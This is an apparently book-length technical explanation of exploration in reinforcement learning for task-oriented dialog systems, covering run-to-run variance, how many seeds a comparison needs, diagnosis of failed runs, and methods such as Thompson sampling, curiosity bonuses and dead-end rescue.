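A low completion rate can result from either exploration failure or poor credit assignment. Exploration has failed if the training data contain no successful dialogs. If there are successes but the algorithm doesn't identify which actions caused them, the problem is credit assignment. Better credit assignment can't help when every dialog in a run earned the same reward, because there is no difference in reward to attribute to particular actions.

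When only one exact sequence succeeds, finding the first success usually takes far longer than learning from it. One example is a Q-learning system that keeps its estimates in a table, has no replay buffer and chooses at random between equal estimates. With 14 actions to choose from at each of five steps, its first success takes 537,824 dialogs on average. That success gives a positive value only to the fifth action. To pass value back to the fourth, the system has to choose the first four actions correctly again, which takes 38,416 dialogs on average. The third action then takes 2,744, the second 196 and the first 14. The whole process takes about 579,000 dialogs, 93% of them to reach the first success.

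With the policy gradient, the effect of one success depends on the learning rate. In the same five-action task, with separate probabilities for each turn and a baseline of zero, a learning rate of 1 means that the first success raises the probability of another from 1 in 537,824 to about 1 in 14,000, and the second raises it to about 1 in 720. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first success raises the probability by only about 4%. Training at that rate could produce the sequence once, barely change the policy, and never produce the sequence again.

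A replay buffer avoids this waste by letting the program train on the same success many times. Lipton and colleagues used one in their experiments. Without example dialogs in the buffer, none of their methods succeeded even once, including those designed to explore well. With a single successful dialog in the buffer, learning could begin. The algorithm could evidently learn from a success, so the main obstacle was finding one. Williams and Zweig did not run such a test on the phone system.

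### How the difficulty grows with length

The time to find a sequence at random grows exponentially with its length, because each additional action multiplies that time by the number of choices. Some exploration methods avoid this growth by keeping track of what the system has already tried. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a problem called deep sea. The system starts in the top left corner of a grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. Each action moves it down one row and either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either a treasure worth 1 point or a bomb worth −1 point, with equal probability, and the system can reach it only by moving right every time. Each of these moves subtracts a small amount from the score, 0.01 points in total. The system also has to learn which of its two actions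 moves it right in each position.

A system that maximizes its expected reward never looks in the chest, because the treasure and the bomb cancel out in its estimate and the moves toward the chest are sure to reduce its reward. Random exploration takes about $2^N$ episodes to reach a chest $N$ steps away. An optimistic system treats the chest as holding treasure until it observes otherwise. It repeats the moves it has already learned, tries an action at the first unfamiliar position and learns from the result which action moves it right. Each episode extends the known path by at least one step, so the system needs at most $N$ episodes. For a path of 20 steps, it needs at most 20 episodes, while random exploration needs about a million.

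Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, prove a more general result. They measure regret, which is the total reward a system loses during learning compared with the best policy. For ordinary Q-learning with an epsilon-greedy policy and estimates that start at zero, they cite a lower bound: there are problems on which regret keeps growing with every step until it reaches the order of $A^{H/2}$, where $A$ is the number of actions and $H$ the length of an episode. Jin and colleagues instead start every estimate at the highest possible return and add a bonus to each update. The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of times $t$ that the system has tried the action in that state. With a high probability that the designer can choose, the regret after $T$ steps is at most of the order of

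$$\sqrt{H^4 S A T}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of states. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks as training continues, and the number of episodes needed for a good policy grows only as a power of $H$, $S$ and $A$. The theorem requires a finite table of states, episodes of fixed length and rewards between 0 and 1. It also requires a learning rate of $(H+1)/(H+t)$, which gives recent updates more weight. With the more common $1/t$, the early estimates have too much influence, and earlier analyses needed exponentially many samples even with exploration bonuses.

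The exponential bounds for policy gradient and epsilon-greedy exploration therefore apply to those particular methods, not to reinforcement learning in general. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* notes that older algorithms such as E³ and R-MAX, which build a model of the environment and seek out its unfamiliar parts, need only polynomially many samples on the chain where the policy gradient vanishes. Directed exploration can also help neural networks. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) reports that the number of episodes its method needed in deep sea experiments grew roughly with the square of the depth.

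These results do not carry over directly to dialog, because their bounds also depend on the number of states. In deep sea there are only $N^2$ positions, and the system can see which one it is in. In a dialog, the state may be the whole conversation so far. With 14 actions, there are 537,824 possible sequences of five system actions, before counting the user's replies. If each sequence led to a different state and only the final reward distinguished the correct sequence from the others, no exploration method could do better than try the sequences one by one. Avoiding repeats would cut the average search to about 269,000 dialogs, half as many as random choice needs.

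Directed exploration can save more than this only if the system can detect when different conversations have led to the same situation, or when an action has made new actions possible. The phone system had some of this information because its input showed which actions the mask allowed. Saving Frank's work number, for example, probably unlocked the last two actions. But the policy-gradient update gave the system credit for reaching that point only if it also completed the call.

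## Why do some runs succeed when others with the same settings fail?

Runs with the same settings can differ simply because some produce the missing sequence before training ends and others do not. If each practice dialog produces the sequence with probability $p$, a run of $N$ dialogs misses it with probability

$$(1 - p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

Suppose $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and a run lasts 10,000 dialogs. About 63% of runs produce the sequence at least once, and 37% never do. The average wait for the first success is 10,000 dialogs, but one run in ten succeeds within about 1,050, and one in ten would need more than 23,000.

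Suppose also that 30% of test dialogs need this sequence. Runs that find it learn it at once and end with a 95% completion rate, while the rest end at 65%. The mean is then about 84% and the standard deviation about 14 points, though no run scores near 84%. The table shows how these figures would change with shorter or longer training.

| Practice dialogs per run | Runs that find the sequence | Mean completion rate | Standard deviation |
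|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 68% | 9 points |
| 5,000 | 39% | 77% | 15 points |
| 10,000 | 63% | 84% | 14 points |
| 30,000 | 95% | 94% | 7 points |
| 50,000 | 99% | 95% | 2 points |

The spread is widest when training lasts about as long as the average wait. In this range, small changes to the task also have a large effect. With four possible actions at each turn, requiring one more action divides $p$ by four and lowers the share of 10,000-dialog runs that succeed from 63% to 22%. If the sequence is much harder to find, nearly all runs fail, so a small spread does not show that training works.

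Real results may fall into more than two groups. If a system has to find three such sequences, and finds each independently with 63% probability, about 25% of runs find all three, 5% find none, and the rest find one or two. With a little noise, these four levels of success can look like a continuous spread.

### How early luck compounds

The first success makes the next one more likely, so an early success helps a run more than a late one. If each success multiplies $p$ by ten, the average wait falls from 10,000 dialogs to 1,000 and then to 100. A run that first succeeds at dialog 2,000 has plenty of time for more successes, but a run that first succeeds at dialog 9,900 has less than a 10% chance of a second one before training ends. At the low learning rate in the previous section's example, a success raises $p$ by only about 4%, so the second success takes almost as long as the first, and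 a tenfold rise in $p$ takes about 59 successes.

Early success on other tasks can have the opposite effect, just as practice on ordinary calls can make the call to Frank harder to learn. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) gives an example from outside dialog. A neural network used PPO, a policy-gradient method, to learn to solve equations step by step. Four classes of equation required a change of variables, which rewrites the equation in terms of a new unknown. In the experiments with 10,000 training equations, every run scored either at most 0.10 or at least 0.27 on new equations, and the best reached 0.91. Runs in the same group used the same code, data and settings.

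The successful runs drew 20–25% of their training successes from each of the four classes. The stalled runs drew at least 85% from a single other class, the easiest during training, and almost none from the four. Compounding would produce this pattern. However, the analysis was done after the runs had finished, so the concentration on one class could be a symptom of the stall rather than its cause.

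A seed that does well in one run won't necessarily do well in another. Training in that study ran in parallel and the order of operations varied, so the scores of two runs with the same seed differed by 0.08 on average and by 0.25 in the worst case.

### What an average hides

In the worked example, each run either jumps from 65% to 95% completion at a different moment or stays at 65%. The mean completion rate after $n$ dialogs is $95 - 30e^{-pn}$ percent, a smooth curve that looks like gradual learning. A plot with one line per run would show the jumps. Quantiles also help, since after 10,000 dialogs the median run is at 95% and the tenth percentile is at 65%. The most direct figure is the number of runs that end below a threshold chosen in advance, which here is 37 out of 100 on average.

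*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) reports a case in which almost no run scored near the average. Sahu and Pandey trained a 35-billion-parameter model to operate websites, using a mixture of reward and imitation of a stronger model's corrections. The hardest of the tasks they repeated ten times required the model to click a filter for remote jobs. A statistical fit put about 40% of the runs near a success rate of 0.09 and 60% near 0.80. They therefore reported the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, instead of the mean and standard deviation. But this was 0.56, which also falls between the two groups. A count of failed runs would have been easier to interpret.

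An earlier draft of the paper had concluded from a result of 0 out of 14 that training could not teach the model this click. Five new runs of the same procedure gave rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76, so the original result was at the low end of a wide range.

Reporting only the best runs hides failures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) notes that this practice was not uncommon, and *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that choosing which seeds to report can bias a comparison. In the worked example, there is a more than 99% chance that the best three of ten runs would all score 95%.

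### How many runs are enough?

If a share $f$ of runs fails, the probability that $n$ runs include at least one failure is $1 - (1 - f)^n$. When one run in ten fails, the chance of seeing a failure is 27% with three runs, 41% with five, and 65% with ten, the number in the phone experiment. A 90% chance takes 22 runs, and a 95% chance takes 29.

Measuring the failure rate takes more runs than detecting a failure. If none of ten runs fails, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Ten failures in 100 runs narrow the range to between 5% and 18%. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model. Two scored near 76% and one scored 68.7%. The paper describes this as a failure in roughly one run in three, but one failure in three runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

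Comparing two methods by their average scores requires a different calculation. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, gives the standard formula for the number of runs per method:

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 \cdot 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference between the methods and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. The constants $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ are 1.96 and 0.84 for a test at the 5% level that detects the difference 80% of the time. Verma measured a standard deviation of about 5 points. With that standard deviation, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44 and a gain of 2 points takes 99. The worked example has a standard deviation of 14 points, so detecting a 5-point gain would take about 130 runs per method.

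Few studies use that many, and the direction of a result can be wrong as well as its size. Sahu and Pandey estimate that, with the variation they measured in their less reliable tasks, a method that is truly 7.7 points better than another would look worse in 33–44% of single-run comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* describes ten runs of one algorithm with the same settings on a simulated running task. The averages of two groups of five runs differed so much that a t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so some splits will show large differences by chance, but a researcher with only five runs per method cannot tell whether this has happened.

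Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, caution that the actual error rates of such tests can differ from the stated ones when the data violate the tests' assumptions. A t-test on a handful of runs assumes roughly bell-shaped results, but runs that either succeed or fail form two separate groups. Comparing the number of failed runs avoids this assumption but also requires many runs. In the equation study, three of five runs succeeded with the original training and six of eight with a method that chose practice equations according to recent progress, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study suggests at least 20 runs per method for a reliable comparison, but detecting a difference between true success rates of 60% and 75% would take about 150 per method.

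Repeated runs also have to vary everything that chance could change. Sahu and Pandey trained 24 models on different subsets of one batch of recorded attempts, and none had a success rate below 0.10. When they collected new batches, three of ten runs fell below 0.10. A proper repeat for a dialog system therefore starts from new network weights and new simulated conversations.

### The spread in dialog benchmarks

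In *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management*, Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017) used PyDial, an open-source toolkit for dialog systems, to compare four learning algorithms on 18 simulated tasks that involved finding restaurants or laptops. They trained every algorithm with ten seeds on each task and tested each policy on 500 dialogs. They called the deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network, "highly unstable", especially in the larger domains.

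Their tables contain only means, and some are hard to explain. In a search for restaurants in San Francisco, the deep Q-network completed 65.0% of dialogs after 4,000 practice dialogs when a mask ruled out unsuitable actions, but 84.3% without the mask, even though it then had more actions to choose from. A few failed runs could have lowered the 65.0% mean, but the paper plots the standard deviation for only three of the tasks and, as with the phone system, gives no count of failed runs.

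The benchmark's exploration schedule made early luck more important. The deep Q-network at first chose a random action 30% of the time, and this share fell steadily to 5% over the first 4,000 dialogs. A sequence that needs five random choices is therefore $6^5$, or 7,776, times less likely at the end of the schedule than at the beginning. If a run has not found the sequence by then, more training may barely help.

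Other runs evidently found successful sequences and then lost them. eNAC, a policy-gradient method, completed 83.6% of dialogs about Cambridge restaurants after 4,000 practice dialogs without a mask, but only 49.4% after 10,000. The time needed to find a successful sequence cannot explain this decline. Casanueva and colleagues suggest that it may have come from settings they had tuned for 4,000 dialogs.

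Later work on PyDial kept some of these habits. *AgentGraph* (2019) again used ten seeds for every model. In *Diluted Near-Optimal Expert Demonstrations for Guiding Dialogue Stochastic Policy Optimisation* (2020), Cordier, Urvoy and colleagues averaged results at five points between 6,000 and 10,000 dialogs to reduce the variance. Their tables show no spread between runs. Averaging within a run smooths out temporary ups and downs, but a run that never finds a sequence scores low at all five points. Verma points out that only the variation between independent runs can determine how many runs a comparison needs.

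### The spread in language models

Several recent experiments with language models show little variation between runs. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports three runs of GRPO on mathematics problems, with average scores of 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5%. In *MLToolBench* (2026), a model learned to carry out machine-learning projects with software tools and was rewarded only for the outcome. Three runs ended at 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%. All three started from the same model, which had already learned from examples, so the differences between their scores reflect only the variation from reinforcement learning.

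Under the waiting-time account, runs with the same settings should all succeed when the starting model already succeeds fairly often, because each run then finds successes early. But even if one run in ten fails on average, a set of three runs would contain no failures 73% of the time.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained models in games where players gain by cooperating but each is tempted to exploit the other. In one game, six of eight runs learned to earn more than the reward for never cooperating, while two stayed at that level. Given equal training time, the failing runs eventually also developed a numerical mismatch that degraded their language, so their low scores may have more than one cause.

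*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that 8-billion-parameter models trained with GRPO ended in one of two states, depending on the seed. In the failed state, the models' predictions had settled into a fixed format and the task provided very little learning signal. The paper calls the split into two distinct states a hypothesis because it is based on only six observations.

Some failures have little to do with luck. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) studied training on attempts generated by an outdated copy of the model. At each of four learning rates, three runs with different random seeds all collapsed in the same batch. At four lower rates, all three runs remained stable. When every run fails at the same point, the settings are a more likely cause than a missed sequence.

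A run may also learn nothing because its network is faulty. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021) studied simulated robots that learned from camera images. Runs that failed completely were a major source of variance. One cause of these failures was that signals inside the network grew until its units saturated, meaning they barely responded to changes in their input. Normalizing the signals reduced the problem. Neither the initial weights nor the initial exploration caused the failures, and more exploration would not have addressed the saturation.

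### Finding out why a run failed

A simulated user has a known goal, so the training program can record results separately for each type of request. For each type, it should log the number of attempts, which dialog produced the first success, and the number of later successes. Regular tests with a frozen policy should also report a completion rate for each type. A rare type needs its own test dialogs. If it makes up 5% of requests, 500 ordinary test dialogs contain about 25 examples, and failing all of them lowers the overall completion rate by only about 5 percentage points.

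The times of first success also give an estimate of $p$, which is the number of runs that found the sequence divided by the total number of dialogs across all runs, counting each run only up to its first success or the end of training. If six of ten runs found the sequence after a combined 25,000 dialogs, and the other four never found it in 10,000 dialogs each, the estimate is 6 in 65,000, or about 1 in 10,800. For 95% of runs to find the sequence, training would have to last about $3/p$, or 32,500 dialogs.

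This forecast assumes that $p$ is the same in every run and does not change before the first success. We can test this by plotting the share of runs still without a success on a logarithmic scale. If the assumption holds, the share falls in a straight line. If the line flattens, the remaining runs have a lower chance of success than the others had, and longer training will help them less than forecast.

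The logs can then separate several causes that lead to the same low score.

| What the logs show | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| No successes on this type of request | The run never tried the full sequence | Multiply the policy's probabilities along a known correct dialog |
| Some successes, but a low completion rate in later tests | The run did not learn from them, or lost what it had learned | Follow the same probability before and after each success |
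| No successes, and imitation cannot teach the sequence either | The network cannot represent it, or its input lacks necessary information | Try a larger network or a more complete input |
| All runs fail at about the same time | The settings make training unstable | Lower the learning rate |

Sahu and Pandey used a similar check on their unreliable click, having the model produce 20 responses to each test screenshot. The correct click appeared in 1.4% of responses before training and 78% after a successful run. The network could therefore represent the right action, but the failed runs had not made it likely enough. Changing the number of trainable weights made no consistent difference, and two runs with identical settings had success rates of 0.05 and 0.86.

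In their test of a different action, the model was supposed to signal that it had finished an order, but it did not do so on any of 15 screenshots before training. The rate stayed at zero in three runs with reward alone, because the model never tried the action and so there was nothing to reinforce. Imitation alone raised the rate to 100% in all three runs, so the network was able to learn the action.

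GRPO trains a language model by comparing several attempts at the same task, so a group of attempts that all earn the same reward provides no learning signal. Verma recommends checking the share of such groups whenever the reward stops rising. If most groups still have mixed rewards, the model may be improving in ways the scores don't yet reflect. If most groups have identical rewards and results on separate test tasks are also flat, learning has probably stopped.

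The share of a batch that still provides a learning signal can rise or fall during training, so it has to be tracked over time. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports two runs on school mathematics that ended with accuracies of 47.0% and 50.3%. In one run this share fell from 184 to 144 out of 256, and in the other it rose from 112 to 168. It also helps to count groups that always fail separately from groups that always succeed, because GRPO learns nothing from either kind, but only groups that always fail can indicate an exploration failure.

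## Can the system explore better on its own?

Random exploration gives an action the same chance whether the system has never tried it or it has failed a thousand times. Directed exploration favors actions whose value is still uncertain or whose consequences the system cannot yet predict, and it solves the deep sea problem quickly. Lipton and colleagues tested whether a form of directed exploration would also work for booking movie tickets.

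Their system had 39 actions. A few were general, such as greeting the user, and the rest came in pairs, one to ask for a detail of a booking and one to state it. The system represented the dialog so far as a list of 268 numbers. It gained 40 points for success, and lost 10 for failure and 1 for every turn. The simulated user made random mistakes, which represented errors in speech recognition and language understanding.

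### Choosing actions with uncertain weights

An ordinary Q-network stores a single number for each weight, so it gives one estimate of each action's value and no indication of how reliable that estimate is. Lipton and colleagues built a BBQ-network, which stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight instead. Drawing every weight from its normal distribution produces a complete network, and each new draw produces a slightly different one. The spread of these networks' estimates for an action indicates how uncertain its value is, and a wide spread means the system still has something to learn about that action.

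The system explores by Thompson sampling. It draws one network at random and takes the action with the highest estimated value under that network. An action's chance of being chosen is the probability that it is the best one, given the system's experience so far. Suppose one of two actions has an estimated value of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other has an estimated value of 4 with a standard deviation of 2. The second action has the higher value in about 31% of draws. If more experience confirms the estimate of 4 and shrinks its standard deviation to 0.1, the system almost never chooses that action again. An epsilon-greedy policy with $\epsilon = 0.1$ would choose it 5% of the time in both cases.

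Training proceeds as follows:

1. Give every weight a mean of zero and the same standard deviation.
2. Hold 50 dialogs with the simulated user. At each turn, draw a network and take its highest-rated action. Store every step in the replay buffer.
3. Freeze a copy of the network. For each stored step, use the copy's mean weights to calculate the fresher estimate $y = r + \gamma \max_b Q(s', b)$.
4. Adjust the means and standard deviations to predict these estimates, going through the data twice. Then freeze a new copy and go through the data twice more.
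5. Return to step 2, for 400 rounds in all.

The adjustment in step 4 minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}\left[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid w)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the current distribution over the weights, $p$ is the one from step 1 and $D$ is the data from step 3. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ has moved from $p$. The second improves as the drawn networks predict the data better. The first term dominates when there is little data, so the weights stay uncertain. As data accumulate, the second term outweighs it and $q$ narrows.

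Lipton and colleagues compared this network with ordinary Q-networks that explored in other ways. Boltzmann exploration samples actions with higher estimated values more often. Bootstrapping gives one network ten sets of outputs and trains each on a random half of the data, so their disagreement indicates uncertainty. The table shows average success rates over five runs, each tested on 10,000 simulated dialogs. In the second version of the task, training began with only the essential details of a booking and added others one at a time. Two of the rows include a surprise bonus, which is an extra reward for unexpected events.

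| Exploration method | All details from the start | Details added during training |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network with Thompson sampling | 50.3% | 68.5% |
| Bayesian network with Thompson sampling and a surprise bonus | 49.4% | 71.2% |
| Q-network with a surprise bonus | 38.9% | 37.5% |
| Q-network, epsilon-greedy | 26.9% | 35.0% |
| Q-network, Boltzmann | 26.6% | 24.4% |
| Q-network, bootstrapping | 25.2% | 31.7% |

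The Bayesian network also did better with human users. In a test with 398 conversations, users rated it significantly higher than the epsilon-greedy system on the full task, and it completed significantly more bookings.

### Where the first success came from

Before training each system in the table, Lipton and colleagues filled its replay buffer with 100 dialogs from a crude rule-based program. The program succeeded 18.3% of the time, so the buffer held about 18 successful bookings. Without these dialogs, no method succeeded even once on either version of the task.

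Lipton and colleagues call this technique replay buffer spiking. The network learns the value of the program's actions, whereas in imitation it would learn to copy them. The best system eventually succeeded almost three times as often as the program. The pre-filled dialogs mainly showed the network that a reward of 40 points existed and that certain actions could lead to it. One success could be enough, and in the first version of the study, they found that 50 dialogs with about ten successes worked well.

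The Bayesian system learned quickly with 1,000 pre-filled dialogs but ended up worse than with 100, probably because the program's mistakes dominated the data for longer. If the buffer kept everything, 1,000 old dialogs would still make up two-thirds of it after ten rounds of practice, while 100 would make up a sixth. Lipton and colleagues suggest discarding the old dialogs once the system reaches some level of performance, as Li, Chen and colleagues did in their movie-booking system.

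Extra randomness could not replace the pre-filled dialogs, and it did not help when they were present. Adding random actions to Thompson sampling brought no benefit. For the ordinary Q-network with a pre-filled buffer, any $\epsilon$ above zero lost more reward during training than $\epsilon = 0$ and led to nearly the same final policy. Thompson sampling nearly doubled the success rate of systems that already had successful dialogs to learn from, but it never found a successful dialog without them.

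### Why uncertainty did not lead to the reward

At the beginning, the drawn networks differ only by chance, and nothing in them favors a dialog that ends in a booking. Lipton and colleagues note that their system starts by exploring uniformly at random, so at first it is no more likely to succeed than any other random system. If one in 750,000 random dialogs succeeds, as estimated earlier, the chance of at least one success in 20,000 dialogs is less than 3%.

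The first failures narrow the distributions, but around the wrong values. After a few hundred failures, the drawn networks' estimates for a question may range from −15 to −20 points, with none near 40. The estimates then differ only in how badly the system will fail, and none indicates that it could succeed. Jin and colleagues avoided this in a table by using optimistic starting values, but these are hard to maintain in a network, where failures with some actions also lower the estimates for others.

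*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Ian Osband and colleagues, addresses the missing optimism directly. It argues that deep reinforcement learning needs an effective "prior", a source of uncertainty that does not come from the data. It proposes adding a fixed random function to each network in a group. The networks' estimates then continue to differ for situations the system has never encountered, and some of those estimates are high. The paper leaves open which functions work best.

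The BBQ-network draws new weights at every turn, so a dialog can begin with one plan and continue with another. Suppose an unfamiliar route to a booking takes five turns, and one in ten drawn networks would follow it. A system that kept the same network for the whole dialog would follow the route in one dialog out of ten, compared with one in 100,000 for a system that draws a new network each turn. For this reason, the deep sea method of Osband, Van Roy and colleagues keeps one draw for a whole episode.

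The uncertainty is more useful on an easier task, where random exploration also finds successes. *Uncertainty Estimates for Efficient Neural Network-based Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (Tegho, Budzianowski and Gašić, 2017) compared five ways of estimating it in a restaurant search with 14 actions, averaging three runs per method. Only the Bayesian network learned roughly as efficiently as a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that estimates uncertainty well but becomes slow with large amounts of data. Three of the five methods, bootstrapping and two versions of dropout (which switches off random parts of the network), were no better than epsilon-greedy exploration.

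### Rewards for novelty and surprise

A different approach adds a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The system trains a second network to predict the next state from the present state and action, and receives a bonus when the prediction is wrong:

$$r'_t = r_t + \beta \,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is a numerical description of the state that followed, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the prediction, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. Two failed dialogs can now have different returns, so the system can learn from them before its first success. If it can predict what happens after a greeting but not after it offers a theater, training makes the offer more likely.

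But an exchange can be surprising without bringing the booking any closer. When the system asks which film the user wants, the answer depends on a goal that the simulator drew at random. The system can't learn to predict the answer, so the question can keep earning a bonus. In the movie task, a bonus of more than 1 point per turn also outweighs the penalty for length, so the system gains by keeping the user talking. A bonus that is too small can't overcome the incentive to end a hopeless dialog early.

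The surprise bonus that Lipton and colleagues tested, called VIME, is less vulnerable to random answers. It rewards a change in what the prediction model has learned:

$$r'_t = r_t + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left[\,p(\theta \mid \xi_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\|\, p(\theta \mid \xi_t)\,\right]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the prediction model and $\xi_t$ for everything that has happened up to turn $t$. Once the model has learned how often users ask for each film, another random answer barely changes it and the bonus fades. With a buffer pre-filled with dialogs, the bonus raised the ordinary Q-network's success rate from 27% to 39%. It did not improve the Bayesian network's results on the full task and improved them slightly on the version with added details. Without the pre-filled dialogs, the bonus did not produce a first success.

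Another way to limit distractions is to predict only the parts of the state that the system can influence. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management*, Wesselmann (2018) trained a network to infer the system's action from the states before and after it. The network learns a description of the state that tends to omit anything that doesn't help with this task. Predicting this description gave better final results than predicting the whole state, but learning was slower. The results were comparable to or better than those of epsilon-greedy exploration, but the description first had to be trained on a small pool of existing dialog data.

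*Stochastic Curiosity Exploration for Dialogue Systems* (Chien and Hsu, 2020) gives the broadest comparison. Chien and Hsu trained Q-networks on 18 PyDial tasks, with ten random seeds each. The average success rate across the tasks was 78.4% with epsilon-greedy exploration, 78.8% with a VIME-style bonus for information gain, and 80.0% with a bonus for prediction error. The prediction-error bonus improved 11 tasks, made five worse and left two unchanged. Chien and Hsu's own method averaged 83.9%. It added a term for mutual information, which measures how strongly the predicted next state depends on the system's action. This term favors surprises that the system causes.

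These tasks cannot show whether a bonus helps a system find its first success, because epsilon-greedy exploration already completed at least 51.8% of dialogs on every task. The increase in the average from 78% to 84% reflects better learning from successes that were already common.

Movie booking offers a harder test. Niu, Ito and Nose (2024), in *Scheduled Curiosity-Deep Dyna-Q*, worked with Deep Dyna-Q, a system that learns a model of the user and practices with it between dialogs with the simulator. They trained a network to predict the size of its own error for each action and added this figure, $c_a$, to the action's estimated value:

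$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left[\,Q(s_t, a) + c_a\,\right]$$

The success rate rose from 86% to 90%, but Niu and colleagues tested each system on 50 dialogs, so the gain amounts to two more successful bookings. Like Lipton and colleagues, they filled the buffer in advance with dialogs from a rule-based program.

Their other experiments varied the order of practice. In easy goals, the system only had to find a ticket, while in difficult ones it also had to answer up to four other questions from the user, such as where and when a film was playing. After a first stage of training on difficult goals, the system succeeded in 56% of tests on such goals without a curiosity bonus and in none with it. The rule-based dialogs in the buffer came from a policy designed for easy goals, so they offered little guidance for difficult ones. The bonus may have led the system to try unfamiliar exchanges before it had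 learned which ones were useful. When training began with easy goals, the system with the bonus reached 98% in the first stage and between 88% and 92% by the end.

*What does the user want?* (2021) rewards the system for gaining information about the user's goal instead of for curiosity about the environment in general. This reward is less likely to encourage aimless conversation, but it is close to reward shaping because the designer has to decide in advance what information is useful.

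### Returning to the point where a dialog went wrong

A wrong action early in a dialog can make every later action useless. If the system misunderstands the date and looks for a showing that does not exist, it may ask another ten questions before the dialog fails. *Rescue Conversations from Dead-ends* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls a state a dead end if every possible continuation from it fails. In three single-task domains, 64% to 88% of an ordinary Q-network's failed dialogs contained a dead end.

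The method tracks how many database entries match what the user has asked for. If an action reduces this number to zero, the method treats the new state as a dead end, returns the dialog to the state before the action, and tries something else. It can do this up to three times per dialog. It also stores the bad action in the replay buffer with an extra penalty so that the system learns to avoid it.

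Zhao and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the replacement. The first bars the action that failed and lets the policy choose again. The second selects the question with the highest information gain:

$$IG(a) = H(N) - \sum_v p(N^v)\, H(N^v)$$

$H(N)$ is the entropy of the matching entries, which measures the uncertainty about which one is right, and $N^v$ is the set that would remain if the user gave the answer $v$. Suppose eight equally likely showings match, two in each of four theaters and all in the same city. Asking for the theater reduces the uncertainty from 3 bits to 1, a gain of 2 bits, while asking for the city gains nothing. When only one entry remains, the system follows hand-written rules to give the user the requested information or book the ticket.

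Going back can greatly shorten the search if the program detects every mistake immediately. Suppose a task requires five right actions, with 14 choices at each turn. A system that could go back after every wrong action and never repeated it would need an average of 7.5 tries per turn, or 37.5 in total. If it could go back at most three times per dialog, its chance of success would be 1 in 9,604, compared with 1 in 537,824 if it could not go back at all. At that rate, 10,000 dialogs would contain about one success on average.

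The table shows success rates at the end of training, averaged over ten runs. MultiWOZ is a collection of dialogs that can involve several tasks, such as finding a hotel and then booking a train.

| Task | Q-network alone | Bar the failed action | Ask the most informative question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 57.5% | 75.9% | 80.2% |
| Restaurants | 41.1% | 77.2% | 75.8% |
| Taxis | 63.0% | 66.5% | 78.2% |
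| Taxis, with 10% errors in the details | 46.8% | 60.2% | 28.1% |
| MultiWOZ | 7.3% | 17.9% | 20.1% |

Asking an informative question worked well when the system heard the user correctly, but when it misheard the user in the taxi task, this method performed far worse than no rescue. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate estimates of information gain. Barring the failed action was more robust because the policy could still explore other options. It is also a better test of exploration, because the informative-question method supplies much of a working strategy through its rules.

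Training included a warm start of 120 epochs, so neither version had to find its first success on its own. The method also requires restoring an earlier state, which is possible in a simulator but generally not in a conversation with a person.

The database test would not suit every dialog. In the call to Frank, who has no cellphone number, the number of matches falls to zero even though the system has done nothing wrong and can still complete the call. A program that treated this as a dead end would return to an earlier turn and steer the system away from a situation it needs to learn to handle. The test would also miss a premature goodbye, which ruins the call without changing the number of matches.

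### Covering more ground with language models

Language models bring a different exploration problem. They begin with sensible habits but often repeat an action that has just failed. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, discourage this with a penalty for any action that produces an observation already seen in the same episode:

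$$r^{\text{extra}}_t = \begin{cases} -c & \text{if the new observation is a repeat} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The penalty $c$ is one-fortieth of the reward for success. Over an episode with $L$ observations, of which $D$ are different, the penalties add up to $-c(L - D)$. For episodes of equal length, the system therefore minimizes the total penalty by seeing as many different observations as possible. Unlike a novelty bonus, the penalty gives no reward for a new observation, so the system cannot accumulate reward by wandering.

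Dupty and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using PPO. They tested it in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as cleaning a knife and putting it away, and in WebShop, a simulated online store. The model completed 94.0% of the chores and 78.3% of the purchases. The published figures for GiGPO, a method related to GRPO, were 86.7% and 65.0%.

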